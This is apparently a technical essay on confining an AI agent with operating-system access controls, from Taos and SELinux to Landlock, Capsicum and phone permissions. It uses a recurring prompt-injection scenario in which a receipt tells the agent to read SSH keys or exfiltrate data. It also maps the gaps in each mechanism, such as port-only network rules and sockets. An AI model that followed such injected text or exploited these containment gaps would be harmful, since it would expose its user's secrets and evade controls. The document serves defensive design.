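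Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used Taos daily for a year. Its main application, the Echo file system, used every security feature in the paper except general delegation, the one closest to what Alice needs. Taos left ordinary requests unsigned because encryption in software was slow, and its machines lacked the firmware to create their start-up keys securely. The year of use is good evidence that the design was practical, but weaker evidence that it could withstand an attack.

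Another difficulty was that many existing programs could handle only simple names. For these programs, Taos shortened "WS for Bob" to "Bob", so the name no longer showed that WS was acting for Bob. In the conference version of the paper, Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1993) said the design's main disadvantage was its incompatibility with other security systems, such as Kerberos.

### From machines to programs

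Martín Abadi and Ted Wobber, two of the Taos designers, later worked on similar ideas at Microsoft Research. In their 2005 paper *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity*, they and Birrell objected that ordinary systems treat every program in a user's session as fully trusted by the user. They wrote that a user may want Microsoft Word to open Word documents but not to read the database of Quicken, a personal finance program.

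In *Authorizing Applications in Singularity*, Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to an experimental operating system. They wrote that Taos had not fully worked out how to authorise compound principals. In Singularity, a principal's name records the chain of programs that led to a request. If Ted logs in and opens a shell that starts the program cat, cat runs as "login@ted + shell + cat". Access lists contain patterns that match such names, so a list can let Ted open a file only through certain programs. A process can't change its own name, and Singularity has no Windows-style impersonation.

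Alice's PDF parser would run as "login@alice + shell + agent + parser", which distinguishes its requests from the agent's. With capabilities, the record may not show who passed one to whom, a problem Singularity also addresses. If process A delegates a channel to process B, the service at the other end receives B's requests as coming from "A + B". As in Taos, A must explicitly allow this.

The checks took about a microsecond or less on a 2 GHz processor when results were cached, and less than a millisecond for a completely new access rule. But the name identifies only the programs, so the same agent would have the same name whether Alice asked it to summarise receipts or tidy her photographs, unless the runtime adopted a different role for each task.

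In *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, Howell and Kotz extended the access-control logic to delegations restricted to part of a principal's authority. Mainstream kernels kept simpler identities, and the current Linux manual lists no compound principal among a process's credentials. Some online services, including Microsoft's identity platform for AI agents, now identify both the party acting and the party it acts for.

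### Alice's task in Taos notation

Suppose Alice creates a role called Receipts for this job. Let Agent stand for her workstation running the agent program, and Parser for the same machine running the sub-agent. To keep the formulas short, they leave out the workstation's part in Alice's own login. Alice adopts the role and delegates:

- (Alice as Receipts) says ((Agent \| (Alice as Receipts)) ⇒ (Agent for (Alice as Receipts)))

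The agent delegates to the parser in the same way. Alice then needs these access lists:

| Object | Principal | Right |
|---|---|---|
| ~/Receipts | Agent for (Alice as Receipts) | read |
| ~/Receipts | Parser for (Agent for (Alice as Receipts)) | read |
| ~/Reports | Agent for (Alice as Receipts) | write |
| Mail to the accountant | Agent for (Alice as Receipts) | send |
| ~/.ssh | Alice | read, write |

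If a receipt contains a hidden instruction to read the SSH keys, the agent may well quote Alice in the request, even though she never asked for it. The system refuses the request because the list for ~/.ssh has no entry for the agent acting for Alice. The results for Taos on the six tests follow.

1. *Agent and user recorded:* yes. The request names both, and Lampson and colleagues note that the system can save the proof behind each decision in its audit log. A program that accepts only simple names would lose the agent.

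2. *A subset of authority:* yes, if Alice prepares the role and the access lists in advance. The mail service would also have to check each recipient against a list. The role matters even with simple names: Taos would shorten "Agent for Alice" to "Alice", but "Agent for (Alice as Receipts)" to "Receipts", provided a certificate made her a member of a group with that name.

3. *Expiry and revocation:* yes, with a delay. Every certificate has an end time, and Alice can cancel the delegation earlier, though this may take up to 30 minutes to have full effect. The delegation also lapses if the process that made it ends, which is awkward if Alice logs out before the report is ready. Lampson and colleagues suggested a service that would renew credentials for long-running jobs, but had not worked out the details.

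4. *Less authority for the sub-agent:* partly. The lists above let the parser read receipts and do nothing else. But the logic doesn't guarantee a reduction, since a delegate adds its own authority to what it receives. With simple names, the parser and the agent would both become "Receipts" and have the same rights.

5. *Restrictions on data after reading:* no. Wobber and colleagues explicitly left out policies based on information flow. Once the agent has read a receipt, nothing in the certificates or the access lists for the files limits where its contents can go.

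6. *Limits the agent can't change:* yes, but only if Alice starts the agent carefully. It can't forge her certificates, because the operating system holds the keys, and it can't edit the access lists without permission. However, a Taos process could inherit authority from the process that started it. If the agent inherited Alice's own authority as well as the delegated one, it could make requests as Alice and rewrite the lists.

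## System-wide mandatory policy: SELinux, AppArmor and Windows integrity levels

In the 2000s, mainstream systems added mandatory access control rather than the compound identities of Taos. Mandatory access control can deny Alice's agent access to her SSH keys even though the agent runs under her account.

### Hooks in the Linux kernel

In 2001 the US National Security Agency presented Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, to the Linux kernel's developers. Several other projects had their own modified kernels with different rules. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wanted a general interface so that the kernel would not have to favour one project. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, LSM. It consists of hooks, which are points in the kernel's code that call a security module just before the kernel accesses an object such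 as a file, process or network socket.

If Alice's agent tries to open one of her SSH keys, the check runs as follows:

1. The kernel finds the file and checks for ordinary errors.
2. The kernel checks the file's permission bits. If they forbid the access, the request fails and the module never sees it.
3. If the bits allow the access, the kernel calls the hook, and the module grants or refuses the request.

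Alice owns the keys, so the agent passes step 2, but a mandatory rule can still stop it at step 3. A security module can only take access away, with a limited exception for root's special privileges. Because the permission bits are checked first, SELinux logs nothing about a request they have already refused, according to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.

The hooks apply to the object that the kernel has already found, so a program cannot exploit a gap between the check and the access, for example by making a file name point to a different file. Wright and colleagues rejected checking each system call as it arrived because that would have left this gap, although it would have required no changes to the kernel.

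The Linux kernel documentation page *Linux Security Module Usage* states that a system can run several small modules but at most one "major" module with a comprehensive policy, such as SELinux or AppArmor. Other tools use the same kernel hooks, including Landlock, which lets a program restrict itself, and eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel.

### SELinux types and domains

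SELinux gives every process and object a label with four fields: user, role, type and security level. Most rules use only the type, which for a process is also called its domain.

Red Hat's manual gives the example of the Apache web server, which runs in the domain httpd_t. Its web pages have the type httpd_sys_content_t, and database files on the same machine have the type mysqld_db_t. An allow rule gives httpd_t access to the web pages, but no rule gives it access to the database files. SELinux denies anything that no rule allows, so an attacker who takes over Apache still can't open the database files.

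A process normally keeps its parent's domain, but it can enter a new one when it executes a program. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* illustrates this with the passwd command, which must change the protected file that holds users' passwords. Its program file has the type passwd_exec_t, and executing it moves the process into a domain that may change the password file. The policy must allow the old domain to execute the program file and enter the new domain. It must also allow the file to serve as an entry point to the new domain. This last requirement stops Alice's shell from entering passwd's domain by running some other program.

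For Alice's agent, the same mechanism can take authority away. The main rules of a policy might be:

```
# Alice's session starts the agent, which enters agent_t
type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
allow unconfined_t agent_exec_t:file { read getattr execute };
allow unconfined_t agent_t:process transition;
allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file entrypoint;

# Read the receipts
allow agent_t receipts_t:dir { open read search getattr };
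allow agent_t receipts_t:file { open read getattr };

# Write the summary
allow agent_t reports_t:dir { search write add_name };
allow agent_t reports_t:file { create open write getattr };

# Connect to mail servers and to the web
allow agent_t smtp_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
allow agent_t http_port_t:tcp_socket name_connect;
```

Here unconfined_t is the domain of an ordinary login session, which SELinux hardly restricts, and agent_exec_t is the type of the agent's program file. A working policy would need many more rules, such as rules for shared libraries and looking up internet addresses.

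The standard policy gives the files in ~/.ssh the type ssh_home_t. No rule here lets agent_t read that type, so a hidden instruction to steal the keys fails. The network rules are much weaker because they refer only to ports. The agent needs the web rule to reach a model on a remote server, but the same rule lets it send the receipts to any other web server. The mail rule doesn't restrict the recipient either.

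Red Hat wrote in May 2026 that SELinux would stop a compromised agent from reading the system's password file, opening a raw network socket and "phoning home". Whether it stops the agent from phoning home depends on the policy, because an agent that can reach its model over the web can usually reach an attacker too.

The PDF parser could have its own domain, parser_t, with access to the receipts but not the network. The administrator could then remove the agent's access to the receipts, so the agent would see only what the parser returned. SELinux's allow rules can require information to pass through an intermediary in this way, which a lattice of secrecy labels can't do. The parser could still return the full text of every receipt, because SELinux doesn't check what the text contains.

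SELinux can also guarantee attenuation. A policy can declare one type "bounded" by another, which limits its permissions to a subset of the other's. The tools that build the policy should enforce this limit, and if they miss a violation, the kernel logs it and removes the excess permissions, according to the blog ImperialViolet (2009). The administrator can't combine this guarantee with the previous arrangement, because a parser bounded by the agent can't read the receipts unless the agent can read them too.

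### Categories for separate copies

Suppose Alice runs one copy of the agent on her receipts and another on her medical letters. Both run in agent_t, so the type rules give them the same access. SELinux can separate the two copies with categories, which are part of the security level in the label. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Category Security (MCS) for data confidentiality* numbers the categories from c0 to c1023. Where the policy enforces categories, a process can open a file only if it has all the file's categories and the type rules also allow it.

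libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines, uses categories to keep the machines apart. Each machine is an ordinary process on the host computer, and all of them run in the domain svirt_t. When libvirt starts a machine, it picks a pair of categories that no other machine is using. In the example in Red Hat's *sVirt Labeling*, the pair is c87,c520, and libvirt puts it on both the process and the files that the machine needs, such as its disk image. Another machine has a different pair and can't open that disk. There are 523,776 possible pairs of 1,024 categories.

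Red Hat's default policy applies categories to virtual machines, containers and a few other services, but not to users, according to Red Hat's *Configuring Multi-Category Security for data confidentiality*. To separate copies of an agent, an administrator would have to add a rule for the agent's domain.

### AppArmor and path names

AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses by default, identifies files by their paths instead of by labels. A simplified profile for Alice's agent could be:

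```
profile agent /usr/bin/agent {
  owner @{HOME}/Receipts/** r,
  owner @{HOME}/Reports/** rw,
  /usr/bin/* mrix,
  network inet stream,
}
```

The kernel applies this profile when someone executes /usr/bin/agent. The profile lets the agent read Alice's receipts and write her reports, and gives it no access to ~/.ssh. The letters "ix" mean that a program the agent starts from /usr/bin, such as a shell, inherits the profile. The last line allows internet connections to any destination.

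Paths are easier to manage than labels. If Alice moves a receipt from her Downloads folder to ~/Receipts, AppArmor lets the agent read it immediately. Under SELinux, a file moved within the same disk volume keeps its old label, so the agent can't read it until someone relabels it. Copying the receipt instead would work, because a new file normally takes its type from the folder.

The disadvantage of AppArmor's path-based rules is that one file can have several paths. Red Hat's manual mentions bind mounts, which make a folder appear in a second place. If a backup script mounted Alice's home folder somewhere under ~/Receipts, AppArmor would let the agent read her SSH keys through the new path. SELinux would still block access because the keys would keep the same label.

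### Integrity levels in Windows

Windows Vista introduced Mandatory Integrity Control, which ranks processes and objects by how much the system trusts them. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. A standard user's programs run at medium, and programs with administrator rights run at high. Windows treats unlabeled objects, including most of a user's files, as medium.

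By default, a process can't write to an object at a higher integrity level, a rule called no-write-up. Windows checks this rule before the object's access list, the reverse of the order in Linux. In both systems, a request must pass both checks. A new process gets its parent's level or its program file's level, whichever is lower.

The no-write-up rule is Biba's rule for writing. Windows doesn't adopt Biba's rule for reading, so a trusted program can read untrusted data, and doing so doesn't lower the program's level. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that a program whose level fell might still have higher-level files open, and closing them could disrupt it. An agent that reads a malicious receipt therefore stays at the same level.

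With the default labels, the integrity check gives these results for Alice's task:

| Step | Agent at medium | Agent at low |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts | yes | yes |
| Write the summary to the reports folder | yes | no |
| Read the SSH keys | yes | yes |
| Send data to an unknown web address | yes | yes |
| Change settings in Alice's profile | yes | no |

At medium integrity, the agent has the same access as Alice's other programs. At low integrity, it can't save the report unless someone gives the folder a low label, but it can still read her keys and send them elsewhere. Running the agent at low integrity does protect its settings, because files in Alice's profile count as medium by default and the no-write-up rule stops a low process from changing them.

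These results match Microsoft's intent, which was mainly to prevent tampering and explicitly not to build an application sandbox. The mechanism's best-known early use was Internet Explorer's protected mode. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* states that the browser at low integrity could still read the user's files and log in to network services as the user. A separate medium-integrity program, called a broker, handled operations such as saving a file.

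Windows also has a no-read-up rule, which by default protects the memory of more trusted processes. An administrator could apply it to Alice's SSH keys to stop agents at the low integrity level from reading them. But the levels form a single scale, so an administrator can't use them to give one agent access to only the receipts and another access to only the medical letters.

### Why these policies suit agents badly

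An administrator writes an SELinux or AppArmor policy for a program and expects it to last. According to Red Hat's manual, SELinux's permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them, can help with developing a policy. The administrator runs the program, reads the log and adds the missing rules. This works well for a web server, which does much the same thing every day. An agent that summarised receipts yesterday may organise photographs today, so its log is a poor guide to what it will need next. Some tasks will fail unless the administrator keeps adding rules for each new one, which eventually gives the agent most of Alice's authority again.

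The programs that an agent starts reveal little about its task. Suppose it writes a script and runs it with the command "python3 summarise.py". The kernel executes python3, and the script is only a file that Python reads. The same python3 file could also run a script that deletes the receipts. SELinux can change the domain when the agent starts Python, but the policy allows only one default new domain for each combination of old domain and program-file type, so SELinux can't use the script's contents to choose between a receipts domain and a photographs domain.

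Red Hat's article from May 2026 describes a related problem in pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Inside a pod, the node program, which may be running the agent, has the same network permissions as curl, a download tool that an injected instruction might start. Red Hat plans to add OpenShell, a sandbox that applies different network rules to different program files. OpenShell would allow separate rules for node and curl, but not for two scripts run by the same Python interpreter.

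Domain changes can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose Alice installs a new version of the agent in her home folder and its program file does not get the type agent_exec_t. The agent then starts in unconfined_t, like her other programs, and none of the restrictions for agent_t apply.

The labels also do not record whom a process acts for. Microsoft's *How can I check the integrity level of my process?* (2022) describes integrity levels as showing whether a process runs normally, with elevated rights or in a sandbox. SELinux labels do have a user field, but Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* states that all Linux users, including administrators, share the value unconfined_u by default.

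On Alice's own computer, the agent's process still has her user ID, so a log entry with that ID and the domain agent_t identifies both her account and the agent. This is better than using a plain user account or a separate account for the agent. It doesn't work if the agent runs as a shared service for Alice and Bob, because the process then has the service's user ID. Even on Alice's computer, the log doesn't show which task she gave the agent.

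Mandatory policies are good for setting limits that the agent can't change. Even if Alice owns a file, her agent can't change the file's SELinux label or the policy unless the policy permits this. But the administrator has to set those limits before anyone knows the task.

### A fresh label for each task

A trusted launcher program could start the agent and give each task its own label, as libvirt does for virtual machines. For this evening's job, it could assign the categories c12,c407 to both the agent process and the receipts. SELinux already lets a process request a label for a program it starts, if the policy permits. The launcher would need that permission and the right to relabel Alice's files. The agent must have neither, because with them it could choose its own limits.

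Categories can only restrict access that the type rules already allow, and every copy of the agent can access a file without categories if its type rules permit it. If agent_t may read ordinary files in Alice's home folder, adding a category to her receipts does not protect her photographs. The launcher would have to add a category to the photographs too, or the administrator would have to give them a type that agent_t may not read.

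Alice's files are also harder to divide than virtual disks. Each disk image usually belongs to one machine, but two tasks may need the same receipts. If the receipts have the categories c12,c407, a second agent with c33,c98 can't read them, and they can't be given a second label for that agent because a file can have only one. The launcher could instead assign a category to each folder and start each agent with the categories of the folders it needs. The type rules would still have to determine which folders the agent may only read and which it may also change. Two tasks that used the same folders would have the same label, so the launcher would need another way to tell them apart in the logs.

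The labels have no end date, so the launcher would also have to stop the agent this evening and remove its categories from the files. Relabelling would block further reads even of a receipt the agent already had open, because SELinux checks access again at the next read if the file's label has changed. Changing ordinary permission bits wouldn't stop the agent from reading a file it already had open. The agent would still keep whatever it had already read, and the categories wouldn't control whom it could email.

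A more flexible approach would give each task its own policy. Smalley's *SELinux Namespaces* documents an extension that lets a container load a separate SELinux policy. The kernel allows a request only if both the container's policy and the host's permit it. Namespaces can be nested up to 32 levels deep by default, so a sub-agent could have its own policy within its parent's namespace, and that policy could not permit anything that a policy above it denies. Smalley's tests confirmed this behaviour but did not cover every type of permission.

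The extension requires changes to the kernel, the software that starts the container and the system inside it. The container's files also need labels that match its policy. The extra checks take time. In Smalley's tests, archived by Openwall (2025), a web server handled about 14,800 requests per second at baseline and 12,900 in a container-style child namespace, a drop of 13%. The baseline varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1,300 requests per second, so the true drop could be noticeably larger or smaller.

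In March 2026, kernel developers were still debating on the Linux Security Module mailing list how programs should request a new namespace (*LSM namespacing API*, 2026). They also had to decide whether creating one should require an administrator-style privilege, a question discussed in a patch thread on the same list. Without that requirement, ordinary programs might misuse the feature on systems whose policies don't yet have rules for it. But the requirement would mean giving every launcher a privilege it might not otherwise have, which would be a risk if an agent took control of the launcher.

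## Sandboxes that programs apply to themselves, 2005 to 2026

SELinux and AppArmor policies need an administrator. Other mechanisms let an ordinary program give up some of its own access and, in most cases, pass the restriction on to every program it starts. Alice could start her agent through a small launcher that first gives up any access the task doesn't need.

### Protecting users from their own programs

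Jonathan Anderson argues in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017) that people now need protection from their own applications as well as from each other, because applications constantly process files from strangers. A hijacked word processor may be able to corrupt its own output, but it should not be able to search the user's home folder for private keys.

Older tools let programs confine themselves only in special cases. The OpenSSH server, which handles remote logins, runs as root, the unrestricted administrator account. Its developers moved the risky code into separate processes that switch to an account with no special privileges and can access only an empty folder until the user has logged in. Both steps require root privileges, which the server already had. A web browser doesn't have those privileges, so Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, had to include a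 helper program that ran as root to confine the processes that display web pages.

### seccomp: limits on system calls

Linux added seccomp in 2005. A process that turned on the original version could make only four system calls: read, write, exit and one for returning from a signal. It could still use files it had already opened. This would suit Alice's PDF parser, which could receive a receipt as an open file and write back text. Seccomp was too strict for most programs. Chromium needed more than a thousand lines of assembly code to forward other calls to a trusted part of the browser.

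Newer versions of seccomp let a program supply its own filter, which the kernel runs at each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter can read the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, so the filter can't read the name itself. A filter can block all network connections, but it can't allow access to ~/Receipts while blocking access to ~/.ssh.

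Some earlier tools checked file names but left a gap between the check and the access. A hostile program could submit a permitted name, then replace it in memory before the access. OpenBSD, a Unix-like system, removed its tool of this kind in 2016. Linux's security hooks avoid this gap.

The kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes and states that it "isn't a sandbox" itself. Filters are easy to get wrong. Jonathan Anderson gives the example of a filter that blocks "open" but allows "openat", which can do the same thing.

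OpenBSD's replacement, pledge, groups system calls into simple categories such as reading files. In the version that Jonathan Anderson examined, a process that had kept the right to execute other programs lost its restrictions when it executed one. An agent would need that right because it runs other programs all the time, so it could have escaped the sandbox with one command.

### Namespaces and bubblewrap: limits on what is visible

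A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file system, the network or the list of running processes. A program called bubblewrap uses namespaces to build sandboxes. It starts with an empty file system, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap*, and the user adds the folders that should appear in it. For Alice's task, the command might be:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
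      --ro-bind /etc /etc \
      --ro-bind ~/Receipts ~/Receipts \
      --bind ~/Reports ~/Reports \
      --unshare-pid --proc /proc \
      /usr/bin/agent
```

The agent can read the receipts and write reports. The folder ~/.ssh does not exist inside the sandbox, so a hidden instruction to read the keys fails with a "file not found" error. But the command leaves the network open. Adding --unshare-net would block all network access, but then the agent could not reach its model or send the report.

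Namespaces can hide a folder or make it read-only, but they can control little else. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) notes that their designers did not intend them for access control. They also add a security risk, because an ordinary process can create a user namespace in which it has all of root's special privileges. These privileges apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process attack parts of the kernel that it otherwise couldn't reach.

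### Seatbelt and AppContainer: profiles and declared capabilities

Apple's Seatbelt, the sandbox in macOS, takes a profile that lists permitted operations. The essential lines for Alice's agent might be:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/alice/Receipts"))
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/alice/Reports"))
(allow network-outbound (remote tcp "*:443"))
(allow network-outbound (remote tcp "*:587"))
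```

Port 443 is for web traffic, including the agent's connection to its model, and port 587 is for sending mail. The kernel checks each operation against the profile. As with SELinux, the profile is separate from the program's code, so the two can stop matching when developers change one and forget to update the other.

Windows 8 introduced AppContainer in 2012. An application's package declares "capabilities", such as access to the internet or the user's pictures. These permissions apply to the whole application and are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. An application in an AppContainer can open a file only if the file's access list grants access both to the user and to either the application or a capability it has declared. An agent running in an AppContainer therefore can't read Alice's SSH keys if their access list has an entry only for Alice.

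This resembles the compound principals in Taos more closely than anything in a standard Linux kernel. But as in Singularity, the second identity belongs to the application, not the task.

### Capsicum: open files as capabilities

Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, brings Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy to Unix. It builds on file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to files and connections it has opened. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes two additions.

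The first is capability mode, which a process enters by calling cap_enter and can never leave. Its child processes are in capability mode too. In this mode, a process can't open anything by a name that applies across the system, such as a full file path, a process number or a network address. It can use only descriptors that it already has, receives from other processes, or derives from those. If descriptor 4 refers to the folder /lib, the process can open "libc.so.7" within it, but not "../etc/passwd" or "/etc/passwd".

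The second addition is a set of about 60 rights that a program can attach to a descriptor. Even a "read-only" Unix descriptor ordinarily lets the file's owner change the file's permissions. With Capsicum, a program can attenuate a descriptor to reading alone before passing it on, and the kernel prevents the receiver from adding the missing rights.

Alice's launcher could open ~/Receipts for reading and ~/Reports for writing, connect to the mail server and the model, and then start the agent in capability mode. The agent could use those two connections but not open any others. It could pass the parser a descriptor for a single receipt. The agent could still send mail to any recipient, unless a trusted program on the other end of the mail connection checked the address.

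Chromium gave Watson and colleagues a good comparison, because different versions of the browser used six different sandboxes:

| System | Mechanism | Lines of code or policy | Gaps in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists | 22,350 | Network; files on many USB sticks |
| Linux | Restricted root folder | 605 | Network; shared memory; needs a helper running as root |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights; coarse control of shared memory |
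| Linux | SELinux | 200 | One domain for all sandboxes; all of /etc readable |
| Linux | Original seccomp | 11,301 | All files readable under the default policy |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 | None listed |

The researchers were assessing their own system, and the 100 lines were enough only because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into separate processes. The table also predates AppContainer and seccomp filters. It is still good evidence that confining one user's programs with access controls designed to separate users takes a lot of extra work.

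Capsicum slows programs only slightly. On a 1.86 GHz processor, it added about 0.06 microseconds to an operation on an open file, and running the compression program gzip in a new sandbox took an extra 2.4 milliseconds. Compatibility is a greater obstacle for agents, because ordinary programs are written to open files by name. A shell in capability mode can't find the programs it is supposed to run, so an agent's tools would need changes or a special environment that opens files for them.

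### Landlock: limits on paths, ports and signals

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets ordinary programs keep using file names. It uses the same kernel hooks as SELinux, but programs can use it without an administrator. Once Landlock is enabled in the kernel, any process can restrict itself in three steps.

1. *Create a ruleset.* The program lists the kinds of access that the ruleset will handle. Landlock denies these by default and, with one exception for moving files between folders, leaves any kind that isn't on the list unrestricted.
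2. *Add rules.* Each rule makes an exception, for example to allow reading in one folder and everything below it.
3. *Restrict itself.* The program applies the ruleset with a call named landlock_restrict_self. It must also give up the possibility of gaining privileges from set-user-ID programs, unless it already has administrator-style privileges.

Alice's launcher could contain the following code. It shortens the names of the access rights, and allow_path and allow_port stand for small functions that each add one rule.

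```
/* 1. Create a ruleset that denies these kinds of access */
attr.handled_access_fs   = ALL_FILE_RIGHTS;
attr.handled_access_net  = CONNECT_TCP | BIND_TCP |
                           CONNECT_SEND_UDP | BIND_UDP;
attr.scoped              = SIGNAL | ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET;
attr.handled_permissions = CAPABILITY_USE | NAMESPACE_USE;
rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

/* 2. Add the exceptions for Alice's task */
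allow_path(rules, "/usr", READ_FILE | READ_DIR | EXECUTE);
allow_path(rules, "/etc", READ_FILE | READ_DIR);
allow_path(rules, "/home/alice/Receipts", READ_FILE | READ_DIR);
allow_path(rules, "/home/alice/Reports",
           MAKE_REG | WRITE_FILE | TRUNCATE);
allow_port(rules, 443, CONNECT_TCP);      /* model, over the web */
allow_port(rules, 587, CONNECT_TCP);      /* mail server */
allow_port(rules, 53, CONNECT_SEND_UDP);  /* address lookups */
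allow_port(rules, 0, BIND_UDP);           /* local port for lookups */

/* 3. Restrict this process, then run the agent in it */
landlock_restrict_self(rules, NO_NEW_PRIVS | LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON);
execve("/usr/bin/agent", args, env);
```

No rule covers ~/.ssh, so the agent can't read the keys. It also can't move them into ~/Receipts and read them there, because Landlock blocks moves that would give a file more access. The agent can't change its settings in Alice's home folder either. This is intended, but an agent that expects to save its transcript there would fail.

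Every process that the agent starts inherits these restrictions, and no process can remove them from itself. A process can only add another ruleset, which becomes a new layer. Landlock allows an access only if every layer allows it. Before starting the parser, the agent could add a layer that allows reading the receipts and using /usr but denies all network access. Suppose a malicious receipt has already misled the agent, which adds ~/.ssh to the parser's layer:

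| Request by the parser | Launcher's layer | Parser's layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a receipt | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Write to ~/Reports | allowed | denied | denied |
| Connect to a web server | allowed | denied | denied |
| Read ~/.ssh | denied | allowed | denied |

The extra rule has no effect, so the parser can't open anything that the agent couldn't. Alice wants this guarantee for sub-agents, and it needs no central policy. But the agent must choose to add the second layer, since otherwise the parser gets the same access as the agent. The kernel allows at most 16 layers, which could matter if sub-agents start further sub-agents and each adds its own.

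Landlock's coverage has grown quickly. In March 2026, Salaün listed rules only for files and TCP ports, plus limits on sending signals and on one type of local connection between programs. By October, the documentation also covered UDP ports, the individual root privileges that Linux calls capabilities, the use of new namespaces, and local connections through named sockets.

Controlling access to named sockets closes an important gap. Many people run ssh-agent, a program that holds their SSH keys in memory and uses them on request. If Alice's AI agent can't read the key files but can connect to ssh-agent's socket, it can still log in to her other machines. If the ruleset covers the newer right, the kernel refuses the connection.

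The October documentation also lists several things that Landlock can't restrict:

- It doesn't control some operations on files, including chmod, which changes permissions, and stat, which shows a file's size and dates. A misled agent couldn't read Alice's keys but could make them readable to other accounts.
- Files that a process opened before restricting itself stay open. The launcher must close any that the agent shouldn't have.
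- Network rules refer to ports and not to addresses, so they leave the same opening as SELinux's port rules: the agent can send the receipts to any web server.

Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün recommends applying whatever the kernel supports, and the example code continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. This makes sense for a program that adds Landlock as an extra precaution. If Alice relies on Landlock to contain an agent, her launcher should not start the agent when the kernel lacks the restrictions she needs.

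Landlock doesn't record whom the agent acts for, since the process still runs under Alice's user ID. The kernel can log denied requests, but by default it doesn't log those from a program that a launcher has restricted, so the code above includes LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON. Successful requests don't appear in this log. A ruleset has no end time, and Alice can't tighten it from outside while the agent runs. To end the agent's access this evening, the launcher has to stop the agent and every process it started.

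### Permissions on phones

Phone systems made confinement the default. Android gives each application its own user ID, so one application can't normally read another's files. In its early versions, developers declared the permissions an application needed, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The list could protect users only if they read and understood it.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested both conditions with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the laboratory study, participants installed a coupon application on their own phones while describing what they were looking at. The researchers did not tell them the study was about security. Of the 24 participants in this part of the analysis, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but didn't look, and 10 were unaware of them. In the survey,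 a similar share, 17.5%, reported looking at permissions during their last installation.

The survey also asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed an application to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. The scoring was strict, because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. Some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls.

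Ten laboratory participants knew about permissions but didn't look at them, and three of those ten said they used to read them but had stopped. About 90% of applications showed a permission warning, so people could easily get into the habit of ignoring them. However, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

The study covers only the system Android used in 2011. Since 2015, Android has asked for the most sensitive permissions while an application is running, as Apple's iOS already did for some. A request for the camera makes more sense just after the user has tapped a camera button. But the question seems pointless to someone who has already decided to take a photo, and people learn to approve such requests without reading them.

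### Choosing a file as the grant

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed removing the separate permission prompt. In their design, a trusted part of the system supplies the buttons and dialogs that give access to the camera, the user's files and other sensitive resources. An application can place such a button in its own window but can't press it or change how it looks. When the user presses the camera button, the application receives one photo, and when the user picks a file in the trusted dialog, it receives only that file.

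The kernel has to make sure that the user meant to press the button. It activates the button only if nothing covers it and it has stayed in place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't slide it under the user's finger at the last moment. The kernel also accepts clicks only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, not from other programs.

The researchers examined 143 uses of sensitive resources in 100 popular Android applications. In 62% of cases, the application needed access only once or for a single session, in direct response to something the user did. They concluded that only five of the applications needed permanent access. They also reviewed browser security flaws involving access to users' resources, and found that their design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.

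This approach fits the start of Alice's task well. She could pick ~/Receipts, ~/Reports and the accountant's address in trusted dialogs, and these choices would both describe the job and grant the access. The design also includes grants tied to a schedule, but it relies on other mechanisms to control data once an application has received it.

It works less well once the agent is running. Most of the 143 uses followed directly from a tap or click, but an agent is useful because it can carry out many steps without one. If Alice asked the agent to find her receipts wherever they were, she couldn't pick the files in advance.

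### Needs that appear during the task

These mechanisms work best when someone knows what a program needs before it starts. The developer writes the filter, profile or list of permissions, or a launcher opens the right files. This can be difficult even for ordinary programs. Watson and colleagues put tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, into capability mode with a two-line change. This stopped it from translating network addresses into names, because a library didn't try to open its settings file until the first lookup, when capability mode blocked it. The researchers found the problem by tracing the program's requests, and fixed it by having a separate program do the lookups.

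Tcpdump would have needed the same file every time, so one correction was enough. Suppose Alice's agent finds a receipt in euros and needs a bank statement from ~/Bank to determine what she paid. The launcher didn't include that folder, and under Landlock the agent can't widen its own access. Alice could restart it with a broader ruleset, or a trusted program outside the sandbox could open the statement and pass it in. Capsicum also lets a program receive access after it has been sandboxed, and Chromium's sandboxes relied on trusted processes for similar requests.

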